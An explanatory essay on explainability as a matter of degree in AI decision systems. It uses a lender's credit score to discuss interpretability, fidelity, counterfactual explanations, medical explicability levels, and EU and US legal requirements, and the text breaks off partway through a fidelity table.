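# Explainability as a matter of degree: how to set and test the transparency of AI decision systems

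## What explainability is and why it comes in degrees

Explainability, in artificial intelligence (AI), is the degree to which a given audience can find out, by whatever means, why a system produced its output. It matters most where software makes or supports decisions about people, such as granting a loan or releasing a defendant before trial. These systems range from ones that would fit on an index card to ones containing billions of numbers, more than anyone could read in a lifetime, with many in between.

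Early AI programs were easier to explain. MYCIN, a research program of the early 1970s for diagnosing bloodstream infections, used rules written by people and could list the ones behind a given diagnosis. In machine learning, an algorithm sets the numbers in a model by fitting them to past data, so there may be no human-written rules to list, and even the developers of a large model may not know why it gives the answers it does. The field that tries to address this problem is usually called explainable AI, or XAI.

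### The parts of a decision model and the words for describing it

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines a model as any fixed function that takes an input and, given certain parameters, produces a prediction. Training is the procedure that sets the parameters. By this definition, Newton's law of gravity is a model in the same sense as a neural network, only much smaller.

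Suppose a lender's model has three parameters. Each £10,000 of income adds 2 points, each year in the current job adds 1, and each missed payment in the past two years subtracts 3. For someone who earns £40,000, has spent two years in the job and has missed one payment, the model outputs 8 + 2 − 3 = 7. To turn this score into a decision, the lender needs a threshold. It would approve the loan with a pass mark of 6 but refuse it with a pass mark of 8, even though the model is the same. The lender can therefore give a true explanation of a refusal in terms of the model's internal state (its weights and intermediate steps) and another in terms of external conditions, such as the missed payment or the pass mark.

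Transparency is how much of a system, including its data and the procedure around it, is open to inspection. Interpretability is the degree to which people can follow the model's own workings without a separate explanation. The lender's score, for example, is about as interpretable as a model can be, but it is not transparent at all if the lender keeps it secret. A black box is a model whose workings its audience cannot see or cannot follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, includes both functions that are too complicated for any human to understand and functions that a company keeps secret. A post-hoc explanation is one that a separate method produces after training, without changing the model.

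Other writers define the same terms differently, which sometimes changes whether a system counts as explainable. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, call a system explainable only if it comes with an automatically generated explanation. By that definition, a plain linear regression is interpretable but not explainable, because its weights alone will probably mean nothing to a layperson. Gambhir and colleagues reserve "explainability" for the possibility of matching what a model has learned to existing knowledge of its subject, and they hold that this first requires some interpretability. European regulation, as Gyevnar and colleagues read it, treats transparency as a means to ends such as accountability, whereas computer scientists mostly treat it as a property of the algorithm and a goal in itself.

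Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that "interpretability" had no agreed technical meaning and covered several distinct ideas. Ten years later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls it ill-defined. *GFGE* (2026) tries to avoid this dispute by defining interpreting and explaining as things people do: an observer interprets, to some degree, and someone who explains constructs an account and communicates it. A claim that one model is "more interpretable" than another means little unless its author says what they measured.

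### The argument for degrees

Even models of the same type can differ in how easy they are to understand. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions in which each path ends in a prediction, called a leaf. A loan officer could learn a tree with 4 leaves, which has 3 questions, in a few minutes. Nobody could hold in mind the 3,999 questions in a tree with 4,000 leaves, even if each were as plain as "is the income above £30,000?" Linear models, which multiply each feature (an input such as income) by a weight and add up the results, also become harder to follow as they grow. Working out a prediction by hand is quick with 5 features, but with 5,000 it takes most of a day for one applicant.

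Lipton concluded that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not interpretable in themselves, and that a deep enough tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) reached a similar conclusion by adding a single property to a model that everyone agrees is transparent and checking whether it became opaque. Adding size was enough. For example, a classifier might separate good film reviews from bad ones by their words. For a fairly short review, one can say roughly that these eight positive words outweighed those four negative ones. As reviews grow longer, the relevant words become too many for anyone to hold in short-term memory, and such a statement no longer explains anything.

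Adding one leaf never makes a readable decision tree unreadable, yet 4,000 leaves are clearly too many, which strongly suggests that readability comes in degrees. Explainability concerns what an audience can actually find out, so it depends on how readable the tree is in practice, not in principle. Gambhir and colleagues illustrate this difference by comparing neural networks to a pseudo-random number generator. In principle a person could work out the generator's next output from its code, but in practice nobody can.

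Explainability also depends on the audience. The engineer who built the lender's score understands what a weight of −3 does, while an applicant who receives the weights may see only three numbers. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) proposes sorting the people around a system by role before asking about its interpretability. But this variation has limits. Lipton granted that the "reasonable" time for stepping through a model is subjective, but noted that human capacity is limited enough to confine the disagreement to several orders of magnitude. A doctor and a statistician may disagree about whether a tree with 40 leaves is interpretable, but they will agree that one with 4 million is not.

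A system can also be transparent in some respects and opaque in others. An expert who inspects a huge decision tree cannot say why, in general, it gives the outputs it does, a condition that Søgaard calls inference-opacity. The expert can still say how the training data produced any one of the tree's parameters, because each reflects a statistic that is easy to recompute. US courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool, to predict whether a person will be arrested again. According to Rudin, people type in its 130-odd inputs from a survey, so the court's side knows what goes in, but the formula that combines them is a trade secret.

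Companies that build large general-purpose models also disclose unevenly. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that they tend to publish evaluations of what their models can do but are weaker at reporting whether the test questions overlapped with the training data. The average company score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though some of that fall may come from changes to the index, which added indicators and new companies in 2025.

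### Partial understanding

Behind the size of models and the skill of audiences there is a more basic reason for degrees, which is that understanding is itself partial. The philosopher Will Fleisher has built an account of explainability on this. On his account a model is interpretable, or transparent, to a person when that person can understand it to a sufficient degree, and it is explainable when it comes with a method whose output puts the person in a position to understand why it made the decision it did. Understanding why something happened, in turn, takes two things. One has to accept an explanation, and one has to be able to do something with the information about causes that it contains. (He offers this as a sufficient condition and leaves room for other routes to understanding.)

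Abilities come in degrees, as the lender's applicant shows. Suppose she scored 7 and the lender refused her because the pass mark is 8. If she learns only that the missed payment counted against her, she knows that avoiding missed payments would help her score. If she learns that it lowered her score by 3 points, she can work out that she would have scored 10 without it. If she also learns the pass mark, she knows that 10 would have been enough and that she was one point short. If she then learns that each year in her job adds a point, she knows that one more year would also have been enough. Each step lets her do something she could not do before, and she never needs to know how the lender arrived at the 3-point penalty.

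Fleisher also argues that people can learn from a post-hoc explanation that contains falsehoods, just as scientists often learn from models they know to be wrong. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that gas molecules do not interact, yet students who learn it understand gases better. LIME, a common post-hoc method, fits a small linear model to the behaviour of a black box around a single case. The black box is not linear, but the small model is simple enough to grasp, marks the features that made little difference by giving them zero weight, and picks out the one causal pattern that the person asked about. The false assumptions in a good scientific model do the same things.

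The comparison seems to show that an imperfect explanation can still give some real understanding. It is weakest on a point that Fleisher raises when he describes the gas law, which is that physicists know well where the law breaks down. A lender with a simplified account of its neural network may not know where that account breaks down, and then it cannot tell which of its explanations are good. Fleisher's account gives a reason to expect no natural line between systems that people understand and systems that they do not, though "to a sufficient degree" does not set a numerical threshold.

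### Why there is no single scale

It would be convenient if every system had one explainability score. The trouble is that several things vary at once. Suppose the lender replaces its three-parameter score with a large neural network and then looks for a way to make the network's decisions clearer. It might write a short set of rules that summarises the network, or a long one. Or it might let a few rules decide the easy applications outright and leave the rest to the network. With invented but plausible figures, the options look like this:

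| Option | Rules to read | Share of applications the rules cover | Agreement with the actual decision, where they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short summary of the network | 5 | 100% | 90% |
| Long summary of the network | 40 | 100% | 98% |
| Rules decide the easy cases, network the rest | 5 | 60% | 100% |

The short summary is smaller than the long one but has lower fidelity, which is how closely an explanation's predictions match those of the model it explains. The option in the last row is as short as any and is never wrong about the applicants it covers, but it doesn't cover the other 40%. To say which is the most explainable, one would have to decide how many points of agreement to give up for a shorter text, and that depends on who is reading and for what purpose.

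Even size can be measured in two ways, for the whole model or for the path to a single decision. Lipton noted that a tree can grow much faster than the path through it. A balanced tree with 4,000 leaves takes any one applicant through only about 12 questions, so the route to a single refusal can be quite easy to follow even though the whole tree is too large for anyone to understand. A linear model with 5,000 features has no such short path. Gambhir and colleagues use a table of stored cases as an extreme example, since anyone can see that it returned a given answer because that was the stored value, but there is nothing general to learn from it.

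Smaller models are not always easier to understand. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) favour small models for tables of meaningful data, but point out that hardly anyone would call a photo classifier interpretable because it looked at only a few pixels. They add that people tend to distrust a very simple explanation of something they know to be complicated. As a possible compromise, they describe a loan model built from several small models, such as one for credit history and one for past defaults.

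Experiments with people also count against the idea of a single scale. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) showed 3,800 participants functionally identical models, varying only the number of input features and whether the workings were visible. They called their results counterintuitive and advised designers to test models on people before relying on their own intuitions about what is clear. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) starts from an earlier finding that people simulate a model's predictions better when it has fewer features. In its own experiment, having fewer features had no detectable effect on how well people picked out the more accurate model (estimated effect 0.02, 95% interval −0.03 to 0.06). A change that helps with one task may therefore not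 help with another. Accordingly, *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, treats the brevity of an explanation as a proxy and leaves interpretability itself to be judged through tests with people.

### What a designer can adjust

Gambhir and colleagues describe interpretability and explainability as "deliberate modeling choices rather than inherent properties". Four such choices do most of the work.

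A designer can limit a model's complexity, for instance by capping the number of leaves in a decision tree or adding a penalty for size during training. A simple component can decide some cases while a black box decides the rest, as in *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019), where the simple component is either a set of rules or a linear model. If a black box makes the decisions, the separate explanation can be brief or detailed, and can cover one decision or the whole model. The organisation that runs the system can also choose to disclose the formula, the training data, the threshold, the test results or none of these.

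Designers can simplify a model only so far before it makes more errors. Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* that, for every problem, a model needs some minimum complexity to reach a given accuracy. Nobody can calculate that minimum for certain, so designers find out how simple a model can be by trying to build simpler ones. If that fails, they can still improve the explanation, and Zhou and colleagues point out that designers can combine the two approaches.

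### Two objections

Rudin rejects the idea that explainability forms a continuous range, at least across the whole field. In her view, a chasm separates models that people can read from black boxes with explanations attached. A readable model supplies its own explanation, which is faithful to what the model computes. An explanation of a black box is a second model. It must differ from the original somewhere, because if it matched perfectly, it could replace the original. Adding detail to the second model reduces the mismatch but never eliminates it.

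This is partly correct. Reading a model's own rules shows its actual workings without error, while any separate account has to be checked for how often it is wrong. That is a difference in kind, but it doesn't mean that the audience's ability to find out why also divides in two. Hardly anyone can read the 4,000-leaf tree, although its rules describe exactly what it does, while a good summary of a black box may give an applicant most of what she wants to know. Rudin herself describes a spectrum among readable models, from fully transparent ones to ones under a single light constraint, such as a prediction that must rise whenever a certain input rises. Rudin and colleagues likewise separate fully from partially interpretable models.

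Some systems also fall between black boxes and transparent models. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) does not treat the two as a dichotomy and studies combinations of them. *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (2018) defines the transparency of such a combination as the share of cases that its readable part handles, which is another meaning of "transparency". A black box scores 0, a fully readable model scores 1, and any value in between is possible. Each case is still handled by either the readable part or the black box, but the system as a whole has a degree of transparency.

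Some evidence from people supports the same conclusion. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reports on work by Andrew Bell and colleagues, who measured explainability in real policy settings. Their measures included whether people could anticipate a model's output and name its key features, and how well people felt they understood it. Explainability did not depend on the type of model alone, and the readable models had no inherent advantage. This is one study, and people can easily feel they understand a model when they don't, so the evidence should not be given much weight, but it does count against judging how explainable a model is by its type alone.

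The other objection is that regulators need a yes-or-no answer on compliance, which they can get from a scale of explainability by setting a threshold. The lender does this with every applicant. Traffic law sets a limit on blood alcohol, even though drunkenness comes in degrees. Researchers already apply thresholds to models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* caps the depth of its decision trees so that a person can still work through them.

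*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) combines a yes-or-no test of explainability with a measure of degree. A model passes the test, and is called inherently explainable, if someone can break it into parts, give a valid explanation for each part, and explain every required combination of parts. The measure, "explainedness", records how much of that work has already been done. Passing the test is sufficient for explainability but not necessary. A regulator could therefore use the test to clear models but could not fairly use it to reject them, because a model that fails may still be explainable in some other way.

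Because explainability can be measured on several scales, a rule that only requires a system to "be explainable" sets no threshold. It needs to name a quantity, an audience and a pass mark. In 2023, Gyevnar and colleagues found that the draft of the European Union's AI Act lacked guidance on how to certify algorithmic transparency. They read the law as concerned with ends, which suggests basing the pass mark on the rule's purpose. If the purpose is to let people contest decisions, an explanation should pass when it gives an ordinary applicant enough information to contest one. Any such line will be somewhat arbitrary. A cap of ten leaves passes a decision tree with ten and fails one with eleven, though no reader would notice the difference, and rules about age and speed are arbitrary in the same way.

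## Choosing what to explain, to whom and how fully

A lender that wants to explain its refusals must decide what to explain before deciding how much detail to give. It can describe how its model works out a score, or it can name the facts on which the score depended. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) drew this distinction in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, while asking what European data protection law should give people who receive automated decisions. They observed that "explanation" had usually meant an attempt to convey an algorithm's internal state or logic, and proposed telling people about external facts instead. A bank might write, for instance, that it refused a loan because the applicant's income was £30,000, and that it would have offered one at £45,000. A counterfactual explanation like this states what would have had to be different for the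 decision to change, without describing how the model reached it.

### Internal state and external conditions

Wachter and colleagues call the distinction crucial because laypeople can use some explanations much more easily than others. The internal state of a modern model can consist of millions of interdependent variables, which are extremely hard to convey in a way that lets someone reason about what the model will do. Even the small neural network they trained to predict law students' first-year grades from three inputs (race, entrance exam score and earlier grades) had 941 weights by their count, none of which would mean much to a student. But a student who scored 30.5 in the exam and had a predicted grade a little below average could easily use the fact that a score of 33.0 would have raised the prediction to the average.

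Early AI programs mostly gave explanations of this second kind. A rule-based program might justify a tax cut by citing high inflation and a trade deficit. This implies the counterfactuals that it would not have recommended the cut if inflation had been lower or if there had been no deficit. MYCIN's rules similarly cited visible properties of a bacterium. People had already decided what counted as high inflation, so nobody expected the program to explain that. Machine learning moved such judgments into the model, and researchers began to use "explanation" for accounts of what happens inside the model.

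### Three aims for the person affected

According to Wachter and colleagues, an explanation can help someone understand why a decision was made, contest it, or learn what to change to get a better result next time. They argue that none of these aims requires explaining the model's internal logic.

Suppose the lender tells the applicant from the previous section, who scored 7 against a pass mark of 8, that she would have scored 10 without the missed payment. She now understands the refusal fairly well. If she never missed a payment, she also has grounds to contest the refusal, because she knows which entry in her file to dispute. Without this explanation, she would have to check everything the lender holds about her, which for some companies could mean tens of thousands of items. If she did miss the payment, she knows that she will pass once it is more than two years old, provided nothing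 else changes.

That proviso matters for the third aim. Suppose the lender had told her that an income of £50,000 would have been enough, since it would have raised her score to 9. She finds a new job at that salary and applies again. Her income now earns 10 points and the missed payment still takes off 3, but she has lost the 2 points for her years in the old job, so she scores 7 and the lender refuses her again. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that changing one fact can change others. They also point out that such advice is useful only if the model stays the same or the lender agrees to judge her next application by the old model.

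Their claim about contesting decisions is right for factual errors but weaker for complaints about the rule itself. An applicant who accepts that she missed a payment may still think a 3-point penalty is far too harsh. To argue this, she needs to know how the lender weighs a missed payment against, say, an extra £10,000 of income. A single counterfactual doesn't show this, but several would, because each reveals a little more of the trade-off. So the aims can't be neatly sorted by how much of the model the lender has to reveal.

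### Why one kind of knowledge does not supply the other

Someone could know a great deal about what a model's decisions depend on and still not know how it computes them. Suppose the lender's files record late fees as well as missed payments, and that every past applicant paid exactly one fee for each payment missed. A model that subtracts 3 points per missed payment and a model that subtracts 3 points per late fee will then give every past applicant the same score. A complete record of past decisions can't show which of them the lender uses. The difference appears only when someone applies whose bank waived the fee. (Models that perform about equally well on the same data are common, and researchers call the whole collection of them a Rashomon set.)

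In that example, a few well-chosen test applications would settle the matter, but sometimes no test could. The lender might calculate each score with its formula, or look it up in an enormous table that stores the score for every possible combination of income, years and missed payments. Every question of the form "what if her income had been higher?" has the same answer in both cases. An applicant has no reason to care which method the lender uses, but a developer who has to update the system does.

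Knowing the internal state does not automatically reveal the external conditions either. With three weights, the applicant can work out what to change, but only if the lender also tells her the pass mark and what it has recorded about her. If the lender has recorded someone else's missed payment in her file, the weights won't reveal the error. With 941 weights, she is unlikely to work out what to change even if she has her file and the pass mark.

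In principle, a full list of a model's weights determines how its output responds to every change in the inputs, so an expert with a computer could use it to find out what an applicant should change. The simplest way would be to run the model on altered versions of her application and see which ones pass. The applicant could do the same without seeing the weights if the lender let her submit hypothetical applications. A lender should therefore not assume that publishing its model answers its applicants' questions.

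### Conditions that lie outside the applicant's file

The formula that Wachter and colleagues give for a counterfactual explanation covers only the variables that describe the case: the model returned this score because these variables had these values, and with other values it would have returned another. But a decision also depends on choices that other people made. The lender's refusal might have any of these explanations:

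| Condition | What the lender might say | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| The case's inputs | "Without the missed payment you would have scored 10." | The applicant, or the lender if its record is wrong |
| Context supplied to the system | "The system read another customer's credit report." | The lender |
| Training data | "We had few self-employed borrowers to learn from, so our predictions for them are poor." | The developer |
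| Decision threshold | "Your score of 7 would have passed last year, when the pass mark was 6." | The lender |

Supplied context matters most for language models. If the lender uses one to read applications, the result depends on the lender's instructions and attached documents as well as the applicant's answers. Two applicants with identical finances could receive different results because an employee reworded the instructions after the model read the first application, even though the model's weights stayed the same.

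Training data is an awkward case because it influences the decision through the model's weights. It still counts as external because someone chose it and could have chosen differently. But a developer generally has to retrain the model to find out what it would have done with other data. A lender can therefore rarely say with confidence that different data would have changed a particular refusal, though the lender can more easily say what kinds of people the data left out.

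The applicant can act on only the first row of the table. The other rows may give her grounds to contest the decision, but she will not think of them unless someone tells her. A lender that explains every refusal by the applicant's shortcomings may be telling the truth each time while leaving out its own choices. So whoever writes a requirement for explanations should list the conditions that explanations must cover instead of just asking for "the reasons".

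### Matching the explanation to the audience

A developer looking for a fault needs the internal state, because she will often have to make the repair there. An auditor checking whether a model treats groups of people unfairly can usually learn more from its outputs on thousands of cases. Wachter and colleagues expect large statistical analyses to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of single decisions do. Obermeyer and colleagues ran such an analysis in 2019 on an algorithm that US hospitals used to select patients for extra care, and found that it underestimated the needs of Black patients. The cause was an external condition. The developers had trained the algorithm to predict the cost of people's care as a stand-in for how ill they were, and the health system had spent less on Black patients than on others who were just as ill.

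Doctors and patients show how the needs of professional users differ from those of the people affected. In Ursin, Lindner and colleagues (2023), *Levels of explicability for medical artificial intelligence*, ethicists and computer scientists in Germany worked out what a doctor should tell a patient before the patient consents to a procedure that involves AI. They distinguish four levels, using scans and X-rays as their example:

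| Level | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Did anyone use an AI system? |
| Intelligibility | How do AI systems generally work? |
| Interpretability | How does this particular system work, and what are its limits? |
| Explainability | Why did it give this output for this patient? |

The names of the last two levels have different meanings here than elsewhere. "Interpretability" is broader and includes facts about the system's training data and the range of answers it can give, while "explainability" is narrower and covers only the reasons for a single output.

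In this scheme, only disclosure is always required, because a doctor who hides the use of AI deceives the patient. Doctors should also be able to offer the other three levels, and should adjust them to what the patient wants to know and how much is at stake. Patients have a right not to know, so they may choose to hear very little. Ursin and colleagues judge the stakes by how invasive the treatment is, whether doctors can reverse it and how far it may reduce the patient's quality of life. A patient should get the fullest explanation if a system finds lung cancer on an X-ray and the patient may need surgery or chemotherapy as a result, but disclosure is enough if the system only estimates someone's age from an X-ray.

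At the level called interpretability, a doctor can prevent the most obvious mistakes. There were already 209 radiology systems on the market when Ursin and colleagues wrote, and a hospital has to know why it is using the one it chose. A system that can recognise 15 diseases is no use to a patient who has a different one, and a system trained only on data from white men may do badly on everyone else. A doctor can learn which diseases a system recognises and whose data it was trained on without knowing anything about its weights.

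Doctors and patients also want the reasons for an output for different purposes. A doctor will use the output to justify a treatment, or will overrule it, and may have to defend that choice to colleagues. A patient may want to make sense of the illness or change how she lives. If she wants to challenge the diagnosis, Ursin and colleagues agree with earlier writers that she needs four kinds of information:

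- which of her health data the system used and where they came from
- what the training data were like and how experts had labelled them
- how accurate the system is and how its developers tested it
- how far a person, as opposed to the algorithm, made the decision.

All of this concerns external conditions, test results or the procedure around the model. None of it requires an account of the internal state.

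The form of an explanation matters to professionals too. In a study by Gale and colleagues (2018), which Ursin and colleagues describe, doctors gave scores out of 10 to explanations of a system that detects hip fractures. The average score was 4.4 for images that highlighted the relevant region, 7.0 for a written report and 8.8 for the two together. These scores measure preference, though, and doctors might prefer an explanation that doesn't improve their decisions.

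Ursin and colleagues describe their levels as steps of increasing complexity, but their own examples suggest that patients could choose among them instead. They imagine a patient who knows a lot about health but little about technology, and who wants the reasons for her diagnosis but not an explanation of how AI works. She would go straight from the first level to the last. Ursin and colleagues base the scheme on ethical and legal analysis, and do not test whether patients who receive all four levels understand more. They may not, since the paper cites evidence that patients often have a poor understanding of what doctors tell them even when no AI is involved.

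### Accepting systems that nobody can explain

Some philosophers argue that medicine should accept a system whose workings nobody understands, as long as tests show that it is accurate and safe. Alex John London made an influential version of this argument in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked, and still prescribe lithium without fully understanding it, because experience and trials have shown that these drugs help. London saw no reason to hold software to a higher standard, and considered accuracy more important than being able to explain a result.

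In *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Michael Da Silva argues against a strong explainability requirement, under which only systems above some level of explainability could be sold. He defends opaque tools, at least lower-risk ones, if they have passed rigorous performance tests. A strong requirement would rule out many of the deep learning systems that seem most promising for medicine, and he doubts that patients would benefit much from it. He cites a study by Jacobs and colleagues (2021) as evidence that clinicians are more likely to follow a wrong recommendation when it comes with an explanation. He also borrows the point that human judgment is opaque. Experienced doctors are allowed to practise even though they often can't say exactly how they reached a diagnosis.

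Jocelyn Maclure, whose work Da Silva is mainly answering, objects to the comparison with human judgment. A single doctor or judge may reason in ways nobody can inspect, but they work within institutions that make up for this, such as appeals, reviews and hearings where people must give reasons. Maclure sees no equivalent for an opaque algorithm. Because automated decisions can affect people's health, rights and opportunities, he thinks those people are owed reasons they could accept as legitimate, so organisations should have a legal duty to be able to explain and justify such decisions.

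Da Silva replies that medicine already has the institutions Maclure is looking for. In countries such as Canada, a new tool may have to pass clinical trials, a regulator's review of its safety and efficacy, and an assessment of whether it is worth the public's money. Doctors must then use it in line with professional standards. Every stage produces reasons for using the tool, and people can challenge those reasons without knowing how the tool works internally. He admits that some tools escape parts of this process and that critics find the standards of evidence too low, and he proposes raising the standards in response.

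This answers the demand for internal logic well, but it is a weaker answer to the person whose case went wrong, because a test measures how often a system is right across many cases. If a system is 95% accurate, about 50 of every 1,000 patients get a wrong result, and the test doesn't show which 50. A doctor who can see that a result depended on another patient's scan can discard that result. The comparison with aspirin is also imperfect because a diagnostic system's inputs can change. When a hospital buys a new scanner, for example, the old test results may no longer apply. To rely on testing, the hospital must know the conditions of the tests, which is itself a kind of external knowledge.

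The argument is weaker still outside medicine. A lender can measure how many of its borrowers default, but it seldom learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it cannot easily validate its refusals.

Thorough testing can replace much of what people hoped to gain from understanding a model's internal state, but it doesn't replace knowing which facts a particular decision depended on. Da Silva counts a system as explainable only if someone can at least identify the inputs most likely to have produced an outcome and give plausible reasons why the system would rely on them. He would not require this of every tool before it can be sold. But a regulator could allow an opaque system to be sold and still require whoever uses it to tell the people it affects which of their data it relied on.

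### What the law requires

Legislators in Europe and the United States have mostly asked for external conditions, sometimes with a summary of the logic:

| Rule | Who receives the information | Internal logic or external conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The person affected | Both, with the logic in summary |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation using the system | Both, though mainly external conditions |
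| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | Mainly external conditions, plus the system's role in the decision |
| US Regulation B | The credit applicant | External conditions |

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. These include at least the decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Lawyers argued for years about whether this gave people a right to an explanation of a decision made about them. Wachter and colleagues thought in 2017 that it did not, and Ursin and colleagues still took that view in 2023. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in 2025, ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that people do have this right.

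The case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When the customer asked for the logic, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. An expert for the court in Vienna thought that she should receive the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert added that Dun & Bradstreet should also give her a list of scores it had produced with the same method in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

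In a case about credit profiling, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the woman profiled had a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A company can't meet its duty just by sending a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation must let the person understand which of her data the company used, and the company can't withhold it because the system is complex. For this kind of profiling, the Court suggested that a national court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

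That suggestion closely resembles the voluntary practice Wachter and colleagues had proposed eight years earlier. But a single counterfactual is not a safe answer in every case. The Court said only that a national court could find such information sufficient, and its formal ruling refers to procedure and principles. Its non-binding press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people must be able to understand both which of their data the company used and how it used them. A cautious lender would therefore list the facts it considers, say roughly how each one counts, and tell the applicant what would have changed the result. For the three-parameter score, this would fit in a short paragraph.

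Companies often respond to such requests by claiming trade secrecy. Under the ruling, they must then show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the secret against the person's right of access. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR does not allow this. A company may therefore have to disclose the full formula to an official who can check it, while the applicant gets an explanation she can understand.

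The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include most systems for scoring people's credit. Under Article 13, providers must design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, information that helps explain its output. Most of these requirements concern the conditions under which the system works well, though an organisation may need some account of the system's logic to interpret an output properly.

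Article 86 gives the person affected a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. It does not mention the model's logic, although a court might decide that the main elements include some of it. The right is broader in one respect than the GDPR provision, because it also covers decisions a person made based on the system's output. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right.

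Article 13 does not apply yet. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. According to its preamble, late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made compliance a heavier burden than expected. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). According to Leaseurope (2026), the federation of European leasing companies, the requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as a lender's scoring model, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act, so its date may not have moved with theirs, which readers can check in the amended Article 113.

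In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which sets out the details, requires the lender to give the principal reasons. The lender can't simply say that the applicant didn't reach the qualifying score. If it used a scoring system, it may cite only factors that the system scored.

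The official commentary on Regulation B describes ways to pick these factors. In one, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed. Suppose those people averaged 7 points for income, 2 for years in the job and −1 for missed payments. Our applicant's points were 8, 2 and −3, so she fell short only on missed payments, and the lender would give that as the reason.

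The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the regulation, said in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check whether a circular is still in effect before relying on it. Congress wrote the duty itself into the Act, so it applies with or without the circulars.

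Regulation B requires less than the ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. According to the commentary, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone, and may write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. A notice that gave only "missed payments" as the reason could therefore comply. It would help the applicant spot an error in her file, but she would not learn from it that she was one point short, or that another year in her job would have been enough.

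## Measuring how explainable a system is

After a lender decides what to tell applicants, it still has to find out whether the explanation works. It can count the parts of its model in seconds. Comparing the explanation with the model on past applications might take an afternoon, while testing the explanation on people takes weeks and costs money. Only tests on people directly measure what an audience can find out, but the quicker measures can rule out bad explanations before the lender recruits participants.

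Researchers often use automatic measures of explainability without testing them on real users. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, cite a survey in which only about a fifth of the work on automatic measures included such tests.

### Counting the parts

The usual count for a decision tree is the number of leaves. For a linear model it is the number of nonzero weights, and for a set of rules it is the number of rules or of the conditions inside them. Researchers who study neural networks sometimes count the edges (connections) in a circuit, a part of the network that does one particular job. Counts are easy to compute, and anyone can check them.

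They also depend on how someone chose to write the model down. Porcedda (2023), in *Interpretability Is Not Explainability*, proposes a formula for the complexity of a single rule:

complexity = (conditions ÷ different features) × (conditions − 1)

A rule with one condition scores 0. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose income is above £20,000, whose income is below £30,000 and who has missed more than two payments. This rule has three conditions on two features, so it scores 1.5 × 2 = 3. If the lender writes "income between £20,000 and £30,000" as one condition, the rule has two conditions on two features and scores 1. The rule itself hasn't changed, and readers would probably find both versions about equally hard to understand.

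A designer can also lower a count while making the system harder to understand. If the lender merges 20 inputs into a "financial stability index", its linear model may go from 20 weights to one, but an applicant will know less than before. Counts are also hard to compare across types of model, since nobody has shown that a decision tree with eight leaves is as easy to follow as a linear model with eight weights. They work best for comparing two versions of the same kind of model, built from the same features.

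People want a count to estimate effort. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) define complexity as the mental effort an explanation demands, but acknowledge that the formulas in use all measure some form of size.

### Fidelity

When a lender explains a black box with a simpler surrogate model, size matters less than whether the surrogate is right about the black box. For yes-or-no decisions, fidelity is a simple proportion:

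fidelity = cases where the surrogate and the model agree ÷ all cases

If the model produces a score instead, fidelity can be measured by the average gap between the model's scores and the surrogate's, where a smaller gap means higher fidelity. Neither version measures accuracy, because a surrogate with perfect fidelity to a bad model makes all of that model's mistakes.

A single fidelity figure can mislead badly when one outcome is much more common than the other. Suppose a model approves 900 applicants and refuses 100. A surrogate disagrees with it on 10 of the approvals and 50 of the refusals:

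| Model's decision | Applicants | Surrogate agrees | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 900 | 890 | 98.9% |
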